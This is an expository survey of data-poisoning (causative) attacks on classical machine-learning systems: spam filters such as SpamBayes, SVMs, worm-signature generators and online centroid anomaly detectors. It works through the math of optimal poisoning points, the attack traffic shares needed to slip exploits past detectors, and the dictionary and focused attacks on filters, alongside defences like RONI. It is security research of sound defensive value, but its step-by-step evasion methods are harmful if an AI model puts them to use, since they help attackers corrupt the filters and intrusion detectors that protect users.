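# Data poisoning of support vector machines, online learners and forecasting models: the development of causative attacks

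## Training-time attacks, support vector machines and data streams: the background

Data poisoning corrupts a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. A spam filter, for example, may count the words in mail that people have marked as junk and in mail they wanted, then score each new message by those counts. Anyone who can get messages into that training set has some influence over how the filter treats later mail. A causative attack uses this influence to change what the system learns. An exploratory attack doesn't affect training and instead targets the trained filter through its inputs. For example, a spammer might misspell words typical of spam, or add words common in wanted mail, to find a version of the message that gets through.

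The two terms come from Marco Barreno and his colleagues at Berkeley, who published a first version of their scheme in 2006. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) illustrate the causative case with a sales pitch: "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign starts, the spammer sends harmless messages made of the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words can't tell the two apart, so if it learns the harmless message as legitimate mail, it will probably pass the pitch as well. The trick can fail, because the filter has to retrain before the campaign begins and a word with a long record in spam is hard to make look legitimate.

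Underneath this lies an assumption that most learning methods share. Training typically picks the classifier f that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f),

where the sum runs over the training examples x with their labels y, ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions, ρ measures how complicated f is, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. Low loss on old data is a sensible goal only if new data come from the same distribution. An exploratory attacker breaks that assumption on the side of the new data, and a causative attacker can break it on the side of the old. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, considers causative attacks the more fundamental of the two as attacks on learning. Plenty of systems do badly on cleverly altered inputs, but only a system that learns can end up with the wrong model because of what someone fed it.

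### The three axes

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by three independent properties. The first is whether the attack is causative or exploratory. The second is the kind of harm it does. An integrity attack gets hostile input accepted (a false negative, in a system that raises alarms), while an availability attack makes the system fail on legitimate input, usually by blocking it (a false positive). The third is how specific the attack is. A targeted attack aims at one input or a few, and an indiscriminate attack at a broad class of them. The second and third properties divide causative attacks on a spam filter into four categories.

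| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | A spammer trains the filter to pass one message that is ready to send | A bidder for a contract trains the filter to block a rival's offer |
| Indiscriminate | A spammer with many variants of a message trains the filter to pass any of them | A spammer fills junk mail with everyday words until the filter blocks ordinary correspondence |

The cells have soft edges, and Barreno and colleagues describe each axis, the targeted-to-indiscriminate one above all, as a spectrum.

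They also formulate the scheme as a game. The defender first commits to a learning algorithm. A causative attacker then chooses one procedure for tampering with the training data and another for choosing later inputs. After training, each side's loss is measured on the later inputs. An exploratory attacker chooses only the later inputs. The other two axes determine which errors carry a high loss.

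*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) later revised these categories slightly. It added privacy as a third kind of harm and widened availability to cover errors of both types, provided there are enough of them to make the system useless. The wider definition better fits an attack that raises a classifier's error rate regardless of which class is misclassified, as the 2012 attack on support vector machines does.

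### Adding data without being able to edit it

Poisoning is the causative attack that matters most in practice. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov use the word for attacks that inject specially crafted points into the training data, though later authors also use it for altering existing examples. They concentrate on injection because an attacker usually has no access to an existing training database but can often contribute to the next one. For example, security companies gather malware from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks, so an attacker can add training data by attacking a honeypot.

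Live network traffic gives attackers the same opportunity. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, reviewed how defenders of the time collected suspicious traffic. Some systems kept everything sent to a network of honeypots, and others kept everything sent by a machine that had been scanning for addresses. In both cases, an attacker could get traffic collected just by behaving suspiciously, and could choose what that traffic contained.

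With email, attack data reaches the training set through users and their reports. Barreno assumes that the attacker can send mail on which the victim's filter will later train, and calls this the contamination assumption. It holds under several retraining policies. If the filter trains on all incoming mail, the attack messages are included automatically. If it trains only on mail that users have labelled by hand, the attack messages are still included, labelled as spam, because they are spam. Training only on the filter's mistakes makes the attack somewhat harder, but an attacker can try to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

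The limits on an attacker matter as much as the attacker's abilities. In Barreno's version, the attacker writes the body of a message but not its headers, and the message always enters training with the label "spam". If a careful human labels the data, the attacker can still choose the content but not the label. The amount of data the attacker supplies is another limit. If the attacker controls the whole training set, it is hard to see how the learner could learn anything useful, so Barreno and colleagues mostly study partial control and ask how much of it an attack needs.

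### Support vector machines

The support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that Huang and colleagues give, next to Bayesian learners, as a typical choice for spam filtering and intrusion detection. It takes points x with labels y of +1 or −1 and looks for a function f(x) = w·x + b whose sign gives the class. The boundary is where f(x) = 0. On either side of it lie the lines f(x) = +1 and f(x) = −1, and the strip between them is the margin, which has width 2/‖w‖. An SVM prefers a wide margin, but real data rarely separate cleanly, so it tolerates violations at a price. Training minimises

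½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)).

The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to the point's distance from the margin boundary for its class. The constant C sets the weight of these losses relative to the width of the margin. A large C makes the SVM fit individual points more closely, while a small C favours a wide margin even if some points fall inside it or on the wrong side.

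The same solution has a second description, the dual, which is more useful to an attacker because it shows how much each training point contributes. Every point receives a weight α_i between 0 and C, and

f(x) = Σ α_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b, with Σ α_i y_i = 0.

K is the kernel, a measure of similarity between two points. The linear kernel is the dot product and gives a straight boundary. The RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x_i − x‖²/2), decreases with distance and allows a curved boundary. The optimality (KKT) conditions divide the training points into three groups.

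- Margin support vectors have 0 < α_i < C and lie exactly on the edge of the margin, where y_i f(x_i) = 1.
- Error support vectors have α_i = C. They lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, where y_i f(x_i) < 1.
- Reserve points have α_i = 0 and lie safely on their own side, where y_i f(x_i) > 1. Deleting one changes nothing.

A one-dimensional example illustrates the groups. Put a negative point at −1 and a positive point at +1, and set C = 1. The SVM finds f(x) = x, and both points are margin support vectors with weight ½. Now add a point at +3. With a positive label, it is a reserve point and the classifier does not change. With a negative label, the optimum becomes f(x) = −1 for every x, so the classifier labels everything negative. The original point at +1 becomes an error support vector with weight 1, and the added point is a margin support vector with weight ½.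 The size of the damage means little here, because one point in three is far more than a realistic attacker would control. In general, though, a planted point has an effect only if it stays out of the reserve group.

The cap C limits the weight of any one point, but this gives only partial protection because the weight multiplies a kernel value. That value never exceeds 1 under the RBF kernel, but under the linear kernel it grows with the point's distance from the origin, which an attacker free to choose extreme values can exploit.

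### Batches, retraining and streams

The training described so far is batch training, in which the learner sees one fixed set of examples and produces one model. Security systems rarely train only once, because spam and network traffic keep changing. Most commonly, the system collects new examples while it runs and retrains at intervals. Barreno gives the example of an organisation's mail filter that retrains every week. At the other extreme, the examples arrive as a data stream and the model updates after each one. An SVM can also be updated this way. Biggio and colleagues use an incremental method, published by Cauwenberghs and Poggio in 2001, that computes the new optimum from the old one when a point arrives, without solving the whole problem again.

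A learner that retrains or processes a stream can keep all its old data or only a window, such as the most recent thousand examples. A window lets the model follow real change. It also means that poisoned examples eventually expire, so the attacker has to keep supplying them, but while the attack lasts those examples compete with fewer honest ones. In *Paragraph*, a study of worm detection, Newsome, Karp and Song consider a system that has trained on ten hostile samples and then collects ten more. They assume that it retrains on all twenty and call this crucial, because if it learned only from the latest ten, the attacker could stop it from ever settling on a correct classifier.

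Huang and colleagues note that an attacker does not need an adaptive procedure against a learner trained on a single batch of data. If the model retrains repeatedly, the attacker can watch how it responds, adjust the attack, and spread the poisoned data over several rounds.

Some streams consist of measurements with no class labels, such as hourly electricity demand, and there the task is to forecast. The standard simple model is the autoregressive model of order d, AR(d), which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last d values:

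x̂_t = θ₁x_{t−1} + θ₂x_{t−2} + … + θ_d x_{t−d}.

Training estimates the weights θ from past data. Altering one measurement has a greater effect on training here than altering one email has when training a filter, because the measurement is used once as the value to predict and up to d more times as an input.

### What came before: a limit for every learner

The idea of an adversary in the training data is older than spam filtering. Leslie Valiant, who founded the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, introduced malicious errors into it in 1985. In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how many such errors a learner can survive. Each time their learner asks for an example, it gets an honest one with probability 1 − β. With probability β it gets whatever an adversary likes, and this adversary has unlimited computing power and knows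 the true concept, the data distribution and the learner's internal state. To reach an error rate below ε whatever the distribution, the learner needs

β < ε/(1 + ε).

For 90 per cent accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the limit is about 9 per cent of the data. Neither more examples nor a better algorithm raises this limit.

The proof uses two possible truths that disagree about only two rare points, p and q. Under one truth p is positive and q negative, and under the other it is the reverse. Suppose the first holds and p makes up a fraction ε of the positive examples. Whenever the adversary gets to supply a positive example, it supplies q, so the learner sees p with probability (1 − β)ε and q with probability β. Under the other truth the adversary supplies p instead, and the two probabilities are swapped. They are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε), so the positive examples then look identical under both truths,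 and the adversary can make the negative examples look identical in the same way. The learner can only guess which truth holds, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of ε.

The limit is so tight because the errors are malicious. Angluin and Laird had shown that when errors only flip labels at random, some classes of logical formulae remain learnable at any error rate below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still draws this distinction, dividing noise models into benign and adversarial ones. Kearns and Li also prove that if β is below ε/4, a rule that comes close to the fewest possible disagreements with a large enough sample is good enough even when the errors are malicious.

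The theorem does not establish how robust a particular mail filter is. It is a worst-case result over distributions, and its proof uses a distribution in which the decisive points are rare, so a filter on ordinary mail could be much more robust. It could also be more fragile, because the reassuring ε/4 result applies to a learner that minimises its number of mistakes, and practical learners minimise something else. An SVM minimises hinge loss, under which one distant point can outweigh many near ones. The theorem also does not show how to find the training point that would most harm a given model.

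### What came before: misleading a worm detector

By contrast, the 2006 attacks on worm-signature generators were concrete and tied to one kind of learner. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, and a signature is a pattern, such as a set of byte strings, that lets a network device recognise and block it. A polymorphic worm rewrites itself with every copy, but a few bytes must stay the same for it to break into a machine. Polygraph, a system that Newsome and colleagues published in 2005, looked for those bytes by comparing suspicious traffic flows.

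Perdisci and colleagues had the worm send a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy shares long random strings with that copy but lacks the worm's invariant bytes. Polygraph groups flows step by step, always merging the pair whose common strings would cause the fewest false alarms on innocent traffic. Long random strings almost never occur in innocent traffic, so Polygraph merges each worm copy with its decoy instead of with another worm copy, and the resulting signature misses the invariant bytes. One decoy per copy makes half the pool noise, which was enough to stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures. Its designers had reported that it could withstand 80 per cent noise, but both figures can be right because the noise in their tests wasn't crafted to mislead it.

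One obvious remedy is to label the training data more carefully. Newsome and colleagues showed that this isn't sufficient, by attacking their own system with samples that were all genuine worms, correctly labelled. Polygraph's simplest learner, the conjunction learner, builds its signature from every string that occurs in all the samples. The attacker prepares k irrelevant strings and includes each of them in any given copy with probability p. After s samples, about kp^s of these red herrings have by chance appeared every time, and they go into the signature. A later copy that happens to lack even one of them escapes. The expected share of worms that the signature misses is

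1 − p^(kp^s),

and the attacker does best with p = e^(−1/s). With 400 red herrings and a learner that has seen 100 samples, this works out at a miss rate of about 77 per cent. The miss rate does fall as samples accumulate, but a worm spreads while the learner waits. Even on assumptions that favoured the defender, a worm that Polygraph could have stopped at 0.5 per cent of vulnerable machines reached 33 per cent.

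In the taxonomy, the red herring attack is a causative integrity attack. Chung and Mok developed a causative availability attack, the allergy attack, against Autograph, another signature generator. Their attacking machine scans the network so that Autograph classes it as infected, then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests to a chosen service. Autograph derives a blocking rule from these packets and cuts off the service.

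It is less clear how far these results apply beyond signature generators. The red herring attack works because the conjunction learner requires every string to be present, a brittle rule that doesn't apply to a statistical classifier weighing many words against each other. Newsome and colleagues suggested that a related attack, which plants innocent-looking features in hostile samples, would work on Bayesian spam filters. Barreno objected that they hadn't tried the attack on a real system and had assumed a learner that uses only signs of spam, whereas the widely used filter SpamBayes also uses signs of legitimate mail. The worm papers also didn't offer a way to calculate how much damage each additional planted example can do to a learner that averages or optimises over its data.

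## How far injected points can move a running average

The simplest learner for which anyone has calculated the damage per planted example only averages its data. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph calculated this in *Bounding an attack's complexity for a simple learning model* (2006) for a detector that never forgets data, and the result was reassuring for defenders. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, then showed that the outlook is much less reassuring when the detector forgets old data, and worked out what else could limit an attacker.

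A centroid anomaly detector stores the mean c of the data it has learned from and a radius r. It accepts a new point x as normal if x lies in the ball ‖x − c‖ ≤ r, and raises an alarm otherwise. In intrusion detection, x might record how often each short string of bytes occurs in a piece of network traffic. Because traffic keeps changing, the online version updates the mean with every point it accepts and discards every point it rejects. The radius stays fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and an attacker could also poison a radius learned from the data.

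The attacker has an exploit at a point A outside the ball and wants the detector to accept it. The attacker can only add data, so they send points that the detector accepts and learns from until the ball has moved far enough to contain A. In the taxonomy, this is a targeted causative integrity attack. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the current position of the centre. This assumption is somewhat realistic, because anyone who can listen to the traffic can compute roughly the same mean.

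### The best point to send

Let c₀ be the centre before the attack, and let a be the vector of length 1 that points from c₀ towards A. Only movement along a helps the attacker. Kloft and Laskov measure it by the relative displacement,

D_i = (c_i − c₀)·a / r,

which is the distance the centre has moved towards A after i attack points, in units of the radius. If A lies 1.5 radii from c₀, it is half a radius outside the ball, and the attack succeeds once D reaches 0.5.

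Any point that the detector accepts has the form x = c + b, where b is no longer than r. If the new mean covers m points, adding x moves it by b/m. The part of this movement that lies along a is b·a/m. It can't exceed r/m, and it equals r/m only when b = ra. The best point is therefore

x = c + ra,

on the edge of the ball, on the side that faces A. A point farther out would pull harder, but the detector would reject it.

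The attacker loses nothing by picking the best point at each step, as long as the gain from a step depends only on m and not on where the centre is. Under that condition, giving up progress now can't bring more progress later, as it can in some other problems.

### Unlimited memory and a fixed window

Suppose the detector starts with n honest points and remembers everything. The first attack point is one of n + 1 points in the mean and moves it by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The next moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on, so that

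D_i = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i).

Each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/t between n + k − 1 and n + k, because the curve lies above 1/(n + k) until the end of that stretch. Adding up the areas gives Nelson and Joseph's result:

D_i ≤ ln(n + i) − ln(n) = ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to reach a displacement D. This number grows exponentially with D because each attack point also adds weight to the mean that later points have to move.

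Now keep the window at n points. In the version that is easiest to analyse, which Kloft and Laskov call average-out, the detector removes one copy of the current mean for every point it adds:

c_{i+1} = c_i + (x − c_i)/n.

The best attack point lies at distance r from c_i in the direction a, so every attack point moves the centre by exactly r/n, and

D_i = i/n.

The mean no longer gets heavier, so the effort grows only in proportion to the distance. For n = 1,000, the two formulas give these numbers of attack points:

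| Displacement in radii | Unlimited memory | Window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The difference is enormous over long distances but almost vanishes over short ones, because ln(1 + i/n) is close to i/n when i is small compared with n. Unlimited memory also protects a new detector much less than an old one, since the number of points an attacker must inject is proportional to the number of honest points already in the mean.

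Retraining in batches makes the attack harder because all the points in a batch have to fit inside the same ball. If a detector with unlimited memory retrains only once, i attack points move its mean by i/(n + i) of a radius, always less than one radius. To move the mean farther, the attacker needs several rounds of retraining. Later attackers of network monitors also worked this way, adding a little more poison each week.

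Kloft and Laskov consider unlimited memory impractical as a defence because it defeats the purpose of learning online. The accumulated data that slow an attacker also slow adaptation to legitimate changes in traffic. Suppose normal traffic shifts slightly to a new mean. A detector with unlimited memory that has learned from a year of traffic needs another year at the same rate to move halfway there. An average-out detector moves halfway after about 0.69n points, however long it has been running. With a window ten times as long, both the attack and the adaptation need ten times as many points. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, but no choice of n lets the detector follow legitimate changes quickly and malicious ones slowly, because the update formula is the same for both.

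### Which old point to drop

A detector that stores its window must drop one of its n points whenever a new one arrives. If it drops a point at random, that point's expected position is the current mean, so the expected displacement is again i/n, although a single attack can move the mean faster or slower.

The ordinary sliding window, which drops the oldest point, is worse for the defender than average-out, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules as essentially equivalent because the attacker can't influence which point will go. During the first n steps, the window drops honest points from around c₀, whereas average-out removes copies of a centre that has already moved. Each attack point therefore gains (1 + D_i)/n on average instead of 1/n, and after n attack points the displacement is about e − 1, or 1.72 radii. Growth then slows as the window starts to drop the attacker's own early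 points, but with n = 1,000 the attacker still reaches two radii after about 1,160 points instead of 2,000.

Dropping the stored point nearest to the new one looks more promising, because an attack point at the edge of the ball then replaces a neighbour that may also be near the edge, so the mean should barely move. In response, for each stored point x_j, the attacker searches for a location x that lies inside the ball, is closer to x_j than to any other stored point, and makes (x − x_j)·a as large as possible. Standard optimisation software can solve this problem, and the attacker sends the best of the n candidates. As the ball moves, however, a stored point can end up where it will never be the nearest to an accepted point. It then stays in the window permanently and holds the mean back, so the attacker has to replace such points before this happens.

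Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack with a window of 100 points drawn from a Gaussian distribution, in 2 to 100 dimensions, sending 500 attack points in each run. The displacement grew linearly. In few dimensions, the attack was about as slow as one against a learner with unlimited memory. It became faster as the number of dimensions rose, and in high dimensions it was faster than the attack on average-out.

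A rough geometric argument explains most of this. Suppose the n stored points divide the ball into n regions of equal volume, each roughly a small ball itself. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so each region has a radius of about r/n^(1/d). That is also roughly how far an attack point can be from the point it replaces. With 100 stored points, this distance is a tenth of r in 2 dimensions but 95 per cent of r in 100 dimensions. This explains why the rule stops helping for data such as text or network traffic, which usually have many dimensions. It doesn't explain why the attack became faster than against average-out, because the distance it gives never exceeds r.

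### An attacker with a share of the traffic

So far, every new point has come from the attacker. A working system also receives honest traffic, which pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov model this by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability ν. The honest points have mean c₀, the detector uses average-out, and for the moment it accepts every honest point.

An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest point moves it back by D/n on average, because honest points are centred on c₀ and the detector's centre is now D radii away. The expected change per new point is

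[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n.

The forward push stays the same throughout the attack, while the backward pull grows with the displacement. They balance at D = ν/(1 − ν). Solving the recursion from D₀ = 0 gives

E(D_i) = (1 − q^i) · ν/(1 − ν), with q = 1 − (1 − ν)/n,

where i now counts all new points, honest ones included. The factor in brackets climbs from 0 towards 1 and never passes it. An attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic therefore gets an expected displacement of at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. With 20 per cent the ceiling is 0.25, and with half the traffic it is 1. To reach a displacement D on average, the attacker needs a share of more than D/(1 + D), which for two radii is two thirds of all traffic.

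In a simulation with 5 per cent attack points and a window of 100,000, the average displacement stayed close to the formula over 500,000 steps. The formula resembles the certificates that researchers later proved for classifiers, but it limits only the average outcome.

Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for unlimited memory, but the exponential bound applies to an attacker who supplies every new point, so the two aren't directly comparable. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, a detector with unlimited memory has the same ceiling of ν/(1 − ν), as does one with a sliding window. With unlimited memory, each new point moves the centre less over time, but the attacker's push and the honest points' pull still balance at the same place. The protection therefore comes from the honest traffic, and the choice of memory only determines how quickly the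 attacker approaches the ceiling. This weakens the trade-off between forgetting old data and resisting attack. If the attacker's share is limited, a defender can use a shorter window without raising the ceiling, although the centre will then fluctuate more around its expected position.

The assumption that the detector accepts every honest point is unrealistic, because honest points on the far side fall outside the ball as it moves towards A. The detector rejects these points, so they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the false-alarm rate, the proportion of honest points that fall outside the ball. If the rate exceeds α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and the attack has failed.

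The limit caps how much pull can go missing. At most a fraction α of honest points is outside the ball, and since honest points lie within one radius of c₀, each of them would have pulled the centre back by at most (1 + D)/n. Adding this loss to the expected change and solving for the balance point again gives

E(D_i) ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

When α = 0, this equals the earlier ceiling. With 5 per cent attack traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5 per cent, the ceiling rises from 0.053 to 0.058. The full proof also assumes that honest data are spread symmetrically around c₀ along the attack direction, so that returning to the safe state doesn't itself favour the attacker.

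### How far the assumptions hold

The ceiling applies to the expected displacement, and an individual attack can exceed it by chance. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance. For a window of 1,000 and a 5 per cent share, their formula allows a long-run standard deviation of up to about 0.024, almost half the ceiling. The actual spread may be much smaller, since it depends on how much honest traffic varies along the attack direction. But an attacker who can see the centre can wait until chance has carried it unusually far and send the exploit then.

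A more serious problem is that the proof holds only if the honest mean stays at c₀, whereas people use online detectors because normal traffic changes. If honest traffic drifts by a tenth of a radius towards the exploit, the balance point moves by the same amount, which is almost twice what an attacker gains from 5 per cent of the traffic.

The model also assumes that each new point has the same chance of coming from the attacker, which spreads the attack points evenly over time. A real attacker can choose when to send them. With a window of 1,000, a run of 100 attack points during a quiet hour moves the centre by 0.1 radii, even if those points are a tiny part of the day's traffic. The bound is therefore useful only if the defender limits the attacker's share over periods much shorter than the window.

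The false-alarm limit requires an estimate of how often the detector rejects honest points, but alarms aren't labelled as true or false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate confidently. Someone still has to inspect the alarms or keep a set of traffic known to be honest. An attacker might also use the limit to mount an availability attack, by sending odd but harmless requests that raise the apparent false-alarm rate and stop the detector from learning.

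Other assumptions favour the attacker, so relaxing them would make the detector safer. The proofs also cover detectors that use a kernel, where the mean lies in a feature space rather than the original input space. The best attack point in that feature space may not correspond to any real input. Biggio and colleagues count this as a strong disadvantage for the attacker, who has to send actual data and can't place points directly in the feature space. An upper bound on damage remains valid if it overestimates the attacker, but showing that the attack works in practice requires constructing real inputs.

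### Exploits against recorded web traffic

The journal version of the study, Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), gives the fullest account of how this works with real data. For honest data, they drew 2,950 web requests at random from 145,069 recorded over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer defences, to produce 69 attack instances from 20 classes of exploit. They then adjusted the attack requests to match honest ones in details such as web addresses, so that the detector couldn't pick them out by irrelevant differences.

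Each request became a vector that recorded how often each three-byte string occurred in it, scaled to length 1. There are almost 17 million possible three-byte strings, but 250 combined dimensions preserved 99 per cent of the variation. Before any poisoning, the detector scored 0.987 out of 1 on a measure of detection accuracy at false-alarm rates below 1 per cent.

In the first attack, Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker fully controlled new data. The detector kept a window of 250 requests and replaced the stored request nearest to each new one. For one instance from each of the 20 classes, they poisoned the detector until it accepted that instance. This never required injecting more than about 88 requests, or 35 per cent of the window. The centre moved roughly half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, which they attribute to the approximations needed for real requests.

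Finding the byte string that best matches a given set of three-byte counts is computationally intractable in general. The best attack point is a combination of the stored points and the attack direction, so the attacker can instead join pieces of legitimate requests in suitable proportions. The resulting requests can be long enough to attract attention. The attacker can keep them from causing errors by putting the content in a part of the request that the server ignores.

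Kloft and Laskov calculated how large a share of the traffic an attacker needs to control. They trained the detector on 1,000 honest requests, set the radius so that it rejected 0.1 per cent of honest data, and measured how far outside the ball each class of exploit lay. These distances, D, ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. The formula D/(1 + D) then gives critical shares between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent. Fifteen of the 20 classes need between 13 and 15.2 per cent, and the other five need less than 10. Kloft and Laskov summarise the range as 5 to 20 per cent, although their own figures reach only 15.2.

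Simulated attacks agreed well with these predictions. The most distant exploit, which targets a Microsoft web server, had a predicted threshold of 15.2 per cent, and the attack failed with a 14 per cent share and succeeded with 16 per cent. The nearest, which targets the mail administration program WebAdmin, had a predicted threshold of 5.5 per cent, and the attack failed with 4.5 per cent and succeeded with 6 per cent.

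The agreement is good evidence that the mathematics describes the model correctly. It is weaker evidence about a live web server, because the honest data were sampled at random from the ten days, which removes the daily cycles and gradual changes that an online detector is supposed to follow. The false-alarm limit also rests on little data. Kloft and Laskov chose 0.5 per cent after checking the detector against 500 held-out honest requests, so the limit corresponds to two and a half requests. With that limit, the ceiling for an attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic is 0.058 radii. This equals the measured distance of the nearest exploit, so the bound leaves no margin against that exploit.

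Unlimited memory would have given this detector little more protection than a fixed window. At 0.18 radii, the attacker needs 197 points against unlimited memory and 180 against a fixed window. At such short distances, the difficulty of the attack depends on how much honest traffic the attacker has to compete with. The ratio ν/(1 − ν) is the number of attack requests per honest request, so reaching the most distant exploit takes about 179 attack requests for every 1,000 honest ones. Kloft and Laskov argue that this would be far too many requests to be practical on a highly visible site, but on a site that receives 1,000 honest requests a day, the attacker would need only about 179 a day.

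## Spam filters and network monitors that are retrained on live traffic

A centroid detector learns only from points it accepts, so its attacker has to advance in small steps. A spam filter also learns from mail it rejects, so an attacker who wants to block legitimate mail can send messages that are obviously spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Nelson repeated and extended the experiments in his doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010).

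### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of web addresses and header lines. It records whether a token occurs in a message, not how often. Let S(w) be the share of training spam that contains the token w, and H(w) the share of legitimate training mail that contains it. The raw score of the token is

P(w) = S(w) / [S(w) + H(w)].

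A token that has occurred only in spam scores 1, and one that has occurred only in legitimate mail scores 0. A token seen once or twice would get an extreme score on almost no evidence, so SpamBayes pulls the score towards the neutral value of ½:

f(w) = [½ + n(w)P(w)] / [1 + n(w)],

where n(w) is the number of training messages that contain w. To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from ½ and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence, into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less counts as legitimate and one that scores above 0.9 counts as spam. SpamBayes labels everything in between "unsure".

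The filter is vulnerable because a few attack messages can turn a rare token from a sign of legitimate mail into a sign of spam. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a surname that has occurred in only one message, a legitimate one, has a score of 0.25. One attack message that contains the surname raises the score to 0.50, two raise it to 0.62, and a hundred raise it to 0.99. The same hundred attack messages raise the score of a common word, found in 1,000 legitimate messages and 200 spam messages, only from 0.17 to 0.23.

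### The dictionary attack

If an attacker wants the next legitimate message to score as high as possible but doesn't know which words it will contain, the best attack message contains every word. This is because adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score and has almost no effect on the others. Nelson later qualified this slightly, because a changed score can alter which 150 tokens the filter uses, so in unusual cases raising one token's score lowers the score of the whole message.

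An attacker cannot send a message containing every possible token, so Nelson and colleagues approximated one with the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary or the 90,000 most frequent tokens in a collection of Usenet postings, which include slang and common misspellings. This is an indiscriminate availability attack. If the filter blocks enough ordinary mail, the victim will switch it off or keep searching the spam folder, and will see the spammer's advertisements either way.

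The experiments used the TREC 2005 corpus, a collection of 92,189 messages built around the email of the energy company Enron. Nelson trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the total. The filter misclassified 18 per cent of legitimate mail after the Aspell attack and 37 per cent after the Usenet attack. A simulated attack with every token raised this to 96 per cent. These rates count "unsure" as an error, on the grounds that a user who has to search a folder of doubtful mail gains little from the filter.

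The attacker supplies much more data than the figure of 1 per cent suggests. At 2 per cent of the messages, the Aspell attack contains seven times as many tokens as the whole original training set. A limit of 5,000 tokens per message would remove every full-dictionary message and fewer than 1 per cent of the corpus's legitimate ones. Nelson answers that many attachments are missing from the corpus, which makes its messages shorter than real ones, and that an attacker can split the dictionary over several messages. Splitting greatly increases the number of messages, however. The Usenet list takes 18 messages of up to 5,000 tokens, so 101 copies of every word take 1,818 messages, or 15 per cent of the training set. A better-chosen word list reduces the amount of text needed. Messages containing the 25,000 most frequent Usenet tokens were a quarter as long as those containing the whole Aspell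 dictionary but did about as much damage, causing the filter to misclassify 19 per cent of legitimate mail.

### The focused attack

An attacker who knows something about one particular message can use the focused attack, a targeted availability attack that is more effective and needs far fewer resources. For example, a bidder who wants a rival's bid blocked sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival firm, its products and its staff. The attack messages are no longer than normal email, and the attacker can add unrelated words to disguise their purpose.

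In the first experiments, with 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the target's words changed the classification of 60 per cent of the targets, though there were only 20 targets. The attack was more effective in the dissertation's version, which excluded very short targets. The table gives the dissertation's results for training inboxes of about 1,000 messages with 1 per cent contamination, or about ten attack messages.

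| Share of the target's words that the attacker knows | Classed as legitimate | Classed as unsure | Classed as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The attack's success depends on how the victim's mail program handles "unsure" messages. If the program leaves them in the inbox, an attacker who knows half the words in the bid hides it less than a quarter of the time. The same attack almost always works if the program moves them to a separate folder that the victim rarely opens.

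Nelson also tried an integrity attack, called "pseudospam", in which the spammer sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, under the same kind of headers that the later spam will carry. The attack works only if the victim labels these messages as legitimate, so that SpamBayes learns to treat the header tokens as evidence of legitimate mail. With a few hundred such messages in training, the share of the spammer's later mail that SpamBayes failed to label as spam rose from about 10 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Nelson considers the attack's premise less convincing than those of the other attacks, because many users would delete unsolicited articles or mark them as spam.

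### Rejecting messages that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) as a defence against the dictionary attack. It tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one filter on a small sample of trusted mail and another on the same sample plus the candidate message, then compares their accuracy on other trusted mail. If adding the message substantially lowers accuracy, the defender leaves it out of the training data. The sample has to be small so that one message can make a noticeable difference.

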